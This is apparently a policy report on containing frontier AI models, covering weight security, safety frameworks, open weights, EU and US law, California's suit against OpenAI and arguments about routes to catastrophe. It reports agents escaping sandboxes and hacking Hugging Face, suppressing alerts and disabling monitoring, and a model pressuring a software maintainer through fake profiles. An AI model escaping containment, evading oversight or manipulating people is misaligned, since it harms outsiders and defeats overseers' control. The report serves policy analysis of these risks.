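On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use and for integration into other companies' products, along with a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. A version of Sol for everyday conversation followed in ChatGPT on 23 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. That may have been enough time to correct the fault, but the release date alone doesn't show whether OpenAI did.

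Both companies had presented their restrictions as a way to gain time to prepare, so they broke no promise by loosening them. The public version of Mythos also came about two months after the preview, with safeguards the preview had not needed. But there is no condition for release that anyone other than the developer can check, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has finished its safety work or just run out of patience.

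Anthropic's most recent restriction might last longer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays". Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that Anthropic is holding back some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. This narrower account is more plausible because Anthropic had updated its best-known models only three weeks earlier.

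### Keeping the weights from thieves

A developer that limits who may use a model also has to prevent anyone from copying it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring, classifiers or customer checks. They can also alter their copy, and the developer cannot switch it off.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

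| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same organisations, when the theft is a top priority for them |

The difference between level 4 and level 5 is how much effort a state will make. A developer can be safe from a foreign intelligence service for years, then become vulnerable once that service decides that a particular model is worth almost any expense. The best models are the most likely to lead to that decision, so a developer whose models improve needs better security to stay as safe as before.

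Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today. It has also built the restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and replaced some outside software with its own. It had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the two main purposes of the six-week training delay were to secure weights and improve alignment.

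These are serious efforts, but they don't show where Anthropic falls on RAND's scale. A company could reach 18,000 because it searched thoroughly or because it had a lot to fix. A thief may also need only one weakness that the search missed. A convincing claim to level 4 would need something like a test in which a team with a state's skills tried and failed to steal the weights.

The six-week delay is better evidence of caution than the security work, because a company has commercial reasons to guard its weights anyway, and the delay costs more than ordinary protection of trade secrets would.

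A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. The Center for AI Safety reports that American critics accuse Chinese companies of using it to take US capabilities. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, since anyone with an ordinary account can collect answers. Developers can prevent it by withholding the model, which gives them a commercial reason to restrict access to their best systems.

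### What the safety frameworks promise

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, in four groups, adapted from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

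Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
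| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment, including containment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" to mean "information security controls to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration". Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights to an outside machine. Most of what they call containment is therefore what this report calls access restriction. Containment and access restriction overlap where a limit on outgoing traffic prevents a model from sending itself elsewhere.

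The difference matters when someone cites a containment score, because a developer could in principle score well by guarding its weights closely while its agents browse the live web and change files on employees' machines. Stelling and colleagues' two other categories of risk treatment are deployment measures, which are safeguards against misuse such as filters and usage monitoring, and assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model is safe. A sandbox could count as an assurance process, as part of an argument that harm won't follow even if a model is capable of it. But none of the three categories is specifically about what a working agent can reach.

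On the five-step scale, these frameworks are written rules, but most are too vague for an employee to clearly break. Most of the companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Several measure their risk against that of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any one of them appearing to. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were especially underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research questions instead of measures.

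Oversight was weak as well. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, against 75% for Anthropic, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The scores measure companies' written promises, so they would underrate a careful laboratory with a thin document and could overrate a careless one that promised a lot. Scoring also involved judgement. The study predates the incidents of 2026, after which at least OpenAI tightened its rules considerably. OpenAI's November rules for isolating research are closer to containment in the strict sense than anything in the study's definition.

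### Models that anyone can download

A developer gives up all these restrictions when it publishes a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users can also remove the safety training cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Some users weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms help little. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use.

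Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within days of a government order, but nobody could have done so if the model's weights had been available to download on Hugging Face.

Open weights have large benefits too. Businesses can run a model cheaply on their own machines, without sending private data to a supplier, and researchers can study it directly. In July 2026 more than 50 companies signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, arguing that open models support innovation and competition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories don't ask for every model to be open, and they write of reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems. Many of them could therefore accept some restriction on the most capable models, at least for a time.

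Özcan and colleagues similarly want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, with stricter tests for more capable models. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open models would make little sense. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Every restriction described so far has this problem, because it binds only the developer that adopts it.

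### How long a restriction can last

A company that withholds a model to prevent misuse delays that misuse until somebody else offers the same ability without the restriction. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task, and expected the gap to shrink quickly. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that open models were catching up within a few months. They added that the evidence since Epoch's estimate was mixed, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed the gap while Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations.

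These figures differ widely for the two models whose hacking skills led developers to restrict them. In the table, three months is an example of "a few".

| Lag | Open match for Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Open match for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| 5 months | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| 22 months | February 2028 | July 2028 |

The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders was over by the autumn if the lag is three to five months, but has more than a year left if the lag is 22 months. These dates are rough, because the estimates cover many kinds of task and open models may be further behind in hacking than in others, such as mathematics. Withholding a model could also lengthen the lag, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. Open developers that reach the same level might decide not to publish, but a single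 release would end the restriction.

Competitors' closed models could shorten the benefit of withholding a model. Lotz reports that Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He meant to show how much Anthropic was giving up with a six-week delay, but the small gap also limits what Anthropic can achieve by withholding a model. If a rival sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards three months later, criminals will use that one.

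Rivals might copy the restraint instead. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt a responsible practice once they see that it attracts recruits or customers. He says he asks new Anthropic recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Such pressure could make a restriction normal among the leading laboratories. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

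A few months' head start is worth much more against hacking than against biological weapons. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, which is a good reason for programmes like Glasswing even if the lag is short. Defenders may also have a better closed model by the time attackers get the open one. Amodei thinks well-directed AI will be among the best tools against AI that others misuse. The Center for AI Safety, commenting on the open-weights letter of July, was less hopeful and wrote that attackers generally have the advantage. Biological weapons have no remedy as quick as a software update. An AI could help develop a vaccine after somebody released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before it was ready.

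Limiting who may use or copy a model helps least if the danger lies in the model's own goals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. On his view, a company can't gain enough time alone, however well it guards its models, and the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

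## What governments require and what they do themselves

A government can require every developer in its territory to isolate its models, which would give each company less reason to fear falling behind domestic rivals. But the main frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York require developers only to assess risks, report incidents and protect model weights, not to isolate their models. A company could do all of that well while training its agents on the live web.

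### The duties on paper

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

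A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. It comes closest to an isolation requirement, because its security measures include sandboxes around models. The sandboxes are meant to protect the weights, including from a model that tries to copy itself out, and signatories may use equally effective measures instead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without taking their own weights, so a developer could have fully protected its weights and still had the July incident.

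California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover internal use, including the chance that a model gets around oversight. A company whose framework says it does all its training offline would break the law by putting a run online, but it could instead write that it relies on monitoring. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. New York's RAISE Act works similarly, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

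| Text | Duty closest to isolation | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reduce systemic risks and secure the model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a risk framework that covers internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety protocol | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
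| White House accord | Keep models from entering systems in unintended ways | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

Illinois's AI safety act, SB 315, went further in one respect by listing development, as well as release, as grounds for bringing a company under the law, according to the commentator Zhang Ying in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Zhang adds that the core disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment. The laws affect daily work on unreleased models only indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. SB 53 does not require audits, so that requirement presumably comes from the Illinois law.

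As introduced in 2025, a second California bill, SB 813, relied on incentives. A developer could seek certification from a state-approved private body, and certification would help the developer defend itself against injury lawsuits. This would encourage developers to isolate their AI only if the certifiers required it.

The White House accord has no legal force (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026; NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), but its wording is closer to containment than that of any of the laws. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The promise covers both training and deployment, and an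 internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are each supposed to check that it is kept.

Still, the signatories promised a result without committing to a method. They can also decide what counts as "unintended", because a developer that deliberately gives its agents access to the open internet has intended at least the connection. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, its own tests.

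### Do the EU's rules apply before release?

Most of the known failures happened in training or testing, so it matters whether the AI Act applies at those stages. Zhang points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The developer's duties also depend on placing a model on the market. Read literally, these provisions would exempt an experimental model at the stage when its developer has often removed the safeguards.

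In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator of the EU's AI Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The European Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the Act against any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack.

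Even if Regnier is right, his answer concerns what happens after a failure. The power he described would not seem to cover a company whose sandbox has many flaws that its agents have not yet found, because that company has had no loss of control. The Commission could argue that "adequate" cybersecurity includes a sound test environment, but no court has ruled on that, and a developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would presumably contest it.

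### What the EU has asked developers

The AI Office first used its powers within weeks of getting them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date is probably when the news became official, since Zhang reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests that day.

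The EU AI Office sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright and training data. It sent separate questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models. These covered protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks", and the AI-related risks could include a model that attacks the systems that contain it. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the two companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient.

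If the answers to these requests fall short, the Office can evaluate a model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can in extreme cases have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and it is building its own secure test environments. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That would be a sensible rule for products, but withdrawal from the market does not affect a model that stays in the laboratory.

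The Office is also small, with about 125 staff. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) put the enforcement unit at roughly 36 people in August. A team of that size can read a developer's account of its barriers, but it would struggle to attack the barriers of several laboratories every few months. Benifei and outside researchers have asked for more technical staff for similar reasons.

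### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older parts of state law rather than on SB 53. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other prohibits public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community.

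In its deception claim, California alleges that OpenAI promised secure sandboxes and constant oversight but removed protections from its experimental models, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had got out in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

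California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public by then. No court has examined the larger figure, and it is not a count of successful attacks. It may include minor cases, such as an agent sending a message it shouldn't have, and the state complains that OpenAI won't supply the details needed to check.

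California also alleges that, despite the monitor's quick alert, nothing automatically stopped the model that contacted an outside chatbot in September, and its run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If so, the quick alert made little difference. Control Room, which OpenAI announced a week before the suit, would address this particular weakness.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Joana Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). That is an argument for suing more companies, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

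California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A court could instead count violations another way, such as one for each misled customer. California also wants OpenAI to hand over profits from the alleged misconduct.

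An injunction would matter more than these penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* describes the suit as an attempt to make OpenAI adopt monitoring and secure testing environments. If a judge ordered secure testing environments, OpenAI would be legally required to contain its models, even if a rival pulled ahead. An order for monitoring alone would be much weaker. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's observation that OpenAI had found internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

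The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported that 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August that it may have broken the law and had to keep its records. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices nationally, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

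### Governments as testers

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran tests in which models had internet access and their classifiers were turned off. One Anthropic model submitted malicious code to an open-source software project. It then created online profiles and used them to pressure the person who had to approve the code, who refused.

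The institute chose the connection, so this was not a failed attempt at isolation on the scale used so far. Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, defended connected tests, telling TNW that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular has an interest in this view, since its own configuration mistakes let models from several laboratories onto the internet.

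The argument has some merit, and the July result is informative. Few people designing a simulated test would have thought to include a hesitant volunteer whom the model could try to wear down with fake profiles. But the institute could have asked software developers to play that part, with their consent, on a copy of the project. Instead, the experiment's safety depended on a stranger's good judgement. A government that tests this way also weakens its position if it later tells companies to keep dangerous tests offline.

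The institute published what happened, which companies have not always done promptly. The EU's planned test environments may be stricter, since the Commission calls them secure, but it has not described how they will work.

### Governments as customers

American agencies began buying frontier models in quantity before anyone had written rules for containing them. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month the government's purchasing agency arranged for federal offices to use products from OpenAI and Anthropic at a price of $1 for a year. A price that low makes it easy for an office to try a model before deciding what the model should have access to.

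In some ways the military demands stricter containment than a business does. Its classified networks have no link to the public internet, so a model installed there cannot reach outside websites. It may still be able to reach intelligence files or planning software inside the network, where a mistake could do more harm. Separation from the internet was designed to keep secrets in, and it does little to limit how far an agent can move among systems inside the network.

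The government has also used its buying power to press a developer to loosen its limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon pushed Anthropic to accept any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was over what Claude could be used for, not what it could access, so it wasn't strictly about containment. But another supplier could reasonably conclude that it may lose a large customer if it imposes restrictions of any kind.

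### Export controls and China

Export controls restrict who may use a model or the chips needed to train one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, and the Trump administration scrapped it that May. The government could still restrict models without that rule, as it did in June 2026 with a directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Neither the rule nor the directive limited what a model could do inside its American developer.

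The controls can hinder outside checks. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos. An EU official said this could happen again. European regulators may therefore have to judge a model's safety, including how it behaves when someone tries to confine it, without access to the model.

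China also regulates release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion, but exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. They therefore leave much the same gap as American rules for a laboratory that is training an agent. The government has also encouraged developers to publish their weights, and its 2025 action plan for global AI governance presents open-source AI as something to share across borders. Encouraging open release makes commercial sense for a country whose companies want foreign users, but it works against containment.

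Zhang nevertheless expects the law to move towards isolation. Zhang predicts that regulators will come to treat a company training an unreleased model as a kind of "quasi-provider" with its own duties, and advises Chinese firms to prepare with measures that include two layers of network isolation. This is one commentator's forecast, but it treats isolation as something regulators could require of a company, which few of the official texts do.

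On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. An incident channel would help the two governments avoid mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but they would use it only after containment had failed. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to agree within a year on a framework with shared safety measures and common approaches to testing. Business Standard notes that countries would first have to agree on the standards.

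### Which way governments push

Formal enforcement does not appear to have caused OpenAI's move towards isolation. OpenAI announced its stricter research environments six days before the EU sent its first requests, and it resumed training under the offline arrangement more than six weeks before California sued. The prospect of enforcement may have contributed, because by early August the EU's powers were in force and state attorneys general had begun writing letters, which gave the company's lawyers reason to want better barriers quickly.

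The accord had a more visible effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI said its agreements with four outside evaluators "support our commitments" under the accord. OpenAI did not say in the quoted words that political pressure forced it to act, though ITPro reads them as an admission that it did. The accord gave OpenAI a public promise to cite, and the evaluators could find weaknesses that the company would not have found alone.

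Overall, governments push developers slightly towards containing models during training, mostly after something has gone wrong. They probably push against containment in products and in their own offices, because they reward suppliers whose models do more. Neither push seems strong compared with commercial pressure.

### Should a law name the technique?

There is a good case against writing air gaps or sandboxes into law. OpenAI had a sandbox at the time of the July break-in, so it would have satisfied a rule that only required one, but the break-in would have violated a rule against entering other people's systems. Techniques also become outdated quickly, and a law requiring the best practice of early 2026 would have required something OpenAI had replaced by November. A small laboratory whose models cannot yet do much harm might also have to pay for barriers it does not need.

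A rule that specifies results lets engineers find the cheapest way to comply. It also works well with liability, because a developer that must pay for its victims' losses has more reason to isolate its models. The EU shelved its planned AI liability rules, and Benifei and his colleagues regard that as one of the law's main gaps.

A rule about results takes effect only after the result has happened. That is tolerable for a break-in that a company can detect, repair and pay for. It works poorly for harm that nobody can reverse, or harm so large that the developer could never pay for it, because liability beyond what a developer can pay does little to make it more careful beforehand.

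A law could avoid both problems by requiring proof that the barrier works. Developers would state in advance what each frontier model can access during training, testing and internal use. Independent testers with comparable models would then try to get past those limits before the run continues. OpenAI's safety cases and the accord's outside auditor are already partial versions of this idea. A regulator would need the power to halt a run that failed the test, and enough skilled staff to recognize when a test had been too easy.

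## How missing containment adds routes to catastrophe

Governments put little pressure on developers to contain AI, so many systems will probably keep broad access to the outside world. Some writers conclude that a catastrophe no longer requires an AI to escape. One forum post, *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, says that AI will not be contained because nobody tried to contain it.

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) had argued this at more length, in reply to people who thought AI was no threat because we would keep it confined. Sotala argued that the AI might escape, its makers might release it, or people might do whatever it advised. He concluded that methods for confining AI would not be enough even if we knew they worked, since some groups would choose not to use them.

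Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only through some channel to the world.
2. Containment closes channels, so a route through a closed channel needs an extra step, in which the system gets past the boundary.
3. Developers will leave channels open.
4. Routes without the extra step therefore become available, some of them to systems too weak to escape from a box.
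5. So more catastrophe scenarios are plausible than if developers contained their systems.

### Does every route need a channel?

This is close to true by definition if "channel" covers more than network cables. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "access" for the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, including internet connections, cloud computing and personal conversations with users. A chatbot with no tools therefore still has a channel, because people read what it writes and act on it.

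Sotala gives the example of military robots that detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, they are in a sense carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would only remove a formality. Someone who checked only whether the robot could fire a weapon would miss its influence over whom the soldiers shoot.

Containment would do nothing about at least one route to catastrophe. Two states could go to war because one of them was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, even if its system had never left an air-gapped building. The fear behind such a war comes from what people expect the system to do later.

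Knowing that a channel exists also tells us little about the size of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats access as one of three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control. Another is criticality, the importance of the systems the AI interacts with. For example, an agent with one narrow connection to a power grid could do more harm than one with free use of every travel website.

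### Does closing a channel add a step?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares an AI system to Bob, a contractor who cares only about making money for himself. Carlsmith can still hire Bob safely if he pays him for the work and does not give him access to the company's bank account. To steal the money, Bob would first have to break into the account. But if Bob is a very good hacker, breaking in may be easy for him, and Carlsmith may not find out that he has done it. Limits on an AI's options have the same weakness, so they have to improve as AI systems become more capable.

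*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) still recommends such limits to policymakers, because a developer can impose them while a system's abilities and aims are uncertain. It proposes restricting where a system is deployed, what resources it can access and what it may do, and reviewing these limits at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that limits can separate good uses from bad ones, and they deny in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that there are "hands that can be wielded only for good purposes". Their example of Alice is persuasive for a superintelligence that invents new technology.

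It is much less persuasive for an agent with an ordinary job. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) describes a way to find permissions that only a harmful action would need. The method starts from multiple-choice tests about a particular mission, in which some wrong answers describe harmful actions. Analysts list the access and permissions a system would need to carry out those actions, then remove any that the correct answers don't require. For instance, an agent that summarises intelligence reports doesn't need to send messages outside the building.

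The method doesn't help when the right and wrong actions need the same permission. An agent that has to change live software to repair it can also break it. Closing one channel may achieve nothing if the agent can do the same thing through another, as when a company blocks an agent's browser but lets it send email. A human approval step adds an obstacle only if the person can realistically refuse. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on missile-defence systems whose operators had seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

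Containment therefore adds a step to many routes to catastrophe, but how hard that step is depends on the system and on what else its developer has left open.

### Will developers leave channels open?

Containment in 2026 varies by setting. OpenAI trains its frontier models offline, while agents inside companies and on customers' machines often have very broad access. One careless developer with a sufficiently capable model is enough to make a new catastrophe scenario possible, but the total risk would rise substantially only if open channels were common among the dangerous systems.

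Competition is the usual reason for expecting developers to leave AI unconfined, but Sotala lists others. A developer might think the system deserves freedom, or feel confident that it is too weak or too well-behaved to do harm. In 2016, Sotala thought AI researchers were right not to confine their systems, because those systems were nowhere near general intelligence. He hoped researchers would start when that changed, but they would have to notice in time. He also cites the economist James Miller's point that a dying person, or the losing side in a war, might rationally release a dangerous system if it offered a small chance of survival.

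However, a company that gives an AI broad control can lose a great deal if the AI malfunctions. Sotala expects this risk to restrain established companies more than start-ups. But he also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Knight bore that loss itself, while much of the harm from an AI developer's mistakes falls on other people.

### Can a system be too weak to escape and still cause a catastrophe?

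This premise matters most for the claim that less capable systems become dangerous when they are not contained. That claim requires a range of capability in which a system could cause a catastrophe with open access but could not escape containment. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that this range is wide. They think an AI smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely find a way to be dangerous without it.

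Sotala's idea of "crucial capabilities", from his 2018 summary, is a reason to think the range exists. An AI needs only the skills that a particular kind of damage requires to do enormous damage, even if people outperform it at other things. Sotala discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and a system could be excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers. The skill it needs also depends on the defences it faces, so a system that is dangerous in one decade might be harmless in the next.

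If people put an AI in charge of something as important as a nuclear arsenal, it could cause a catastrophe without any skill at escaping, perhaps through a simple misunderstanding. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal needs only human intelligence to start a world war.

Having several AIs could further lower the threshold for catastrophe. An AI that expects a rival to act first may act early, even with a slim chance of success, because waiting would make its chances worse. Such an attempt might fail and still kill a great many people. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that might cause ten million or more deaths, which does not require a takeover of the world.

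The events of 2026 are partial evidence against the idea that missing containment adds routes to catastrophe, at least for hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, only months after METR had judged models at four leading companies too error-prone to do meaningful damage on their own. Such sandboxes therefore do not seem to hold even systems well short of causing a catastrophe. If developers would otherwise build sandboxes like these, going without them adds few routes that depend on hacking skill, because any system capable of a catastrophe could have escaped anyway.

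The more effective containment could be, the more its absence adds to the risk of catastrophe. The premise would therefore be much stronger if a containment system withstood repeated attacks by capable models.

### More scenarios, more risk, or less reliance on one story

People who accept these premises often draw three conclusions as if they were one.

The argument most directly supports the claim that there are more kinds of scenario. Sotala's summary table has two levels of advantage an AI might gain, three ways for it to achieve autonomy, and a choice between one AI and several. That makes twelve combinations, before he varies where the AI's capabilities come from. But this count depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Splitting "an assistant misuses its access" into one scenario for email and another for calendars doubles the number without making anything more dangerous.

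New routes raise the total probability of catastrophe only if they lead to it in cases where the old routes would not have. Suppose a system would certainly have escaped containment and done the same harm a week later. Leaving it uncontained adds a scenario and brings the catastrophe forward, without making it more likely. The probability does rise if containment would have held.

Sotala's aim in 2018 was closer to showing that the concern does not depend on a single story. He agreed with critics of the classic takeover story that it had many specific details, each of which could be wrong. If there are several separate routes, an argument against one does not rule out the others. Someone who thinks escape is implausible still has to explain why a system that never needed to escape would be safe.

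Having several routes to catastrophe makes the concern more robust, but it doesn't imply a high probability. A person could believe in ten routes and still put the total probability of catastrophe at 1%. Having several routes also makes the concern harder to test, because believers can move to another route when events count against one. They should say in advance which observations would lower their estimate of the total, such as a long period in which capable agents had wide access and did no serious harm.

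### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody knows the probability of any of these routes, so every number in this example is invented. The example shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

Suppose there are four routes to catastrophe, one through each boundary: training and testing, use inside the developer, products, and the decision about who may use or copy the model. Suppose also that, without containment, each route has an independent 5% chance of leading to catastrophe over some fixed period. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance that at least one does is about 18.5%.

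Suppose developers set strict limits at every boundary, and each limit fails one time in five. Each route's probability then drops from 5% to 1%, and the probability that at least one of the four leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

| Invented assumption | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No containment | 18.5% |
| Limits at all four boundaries, each failing independently one time in five | 3.9% |
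| Limits at all four boundaries, and one shared failure that opens them all one time in five | 3.7% |
| A limit on training only, failing one time in five | 15.1% |
| Limits at all four boundaries, each failing independently 95% of the time | 17.7% |
| A 25% chance that developers attempt limits at all four boundaries (failing independently one time in five), and otherwise none | 14.9% |

Isolating only training helps only modestly, because the other three routes are unchanged. The last row is a weighted average, a quarter of 3.9% plus three quarters of 18.5%. It represents the view of someone who is fairly confident that developers will not contain their systems, and so expects only a small part of the possible benefit.

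The 17.7% matters for Yudkowsky and Soares, who say both that developers won't box their AI and that a box would not work. If boxes nearly always fail, building none raises the total by less than one percentage point, so people who distrust boxes this much should hardly change their estimate when they learn that nobody is building one. The news should worry people far more if they expected developers to build boxes that would usually hold.

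### How overlap and dependence change the sum

The total is slightly lower if the four limits fail together than if they fail independently. When they fail together, all the danger falls in the same one case in five. In some of those cases, two routes would each have led to catastrophe, but a final catastrophe can happen only once. The total is therefore a fifth of 18.5%, or 3.7%.

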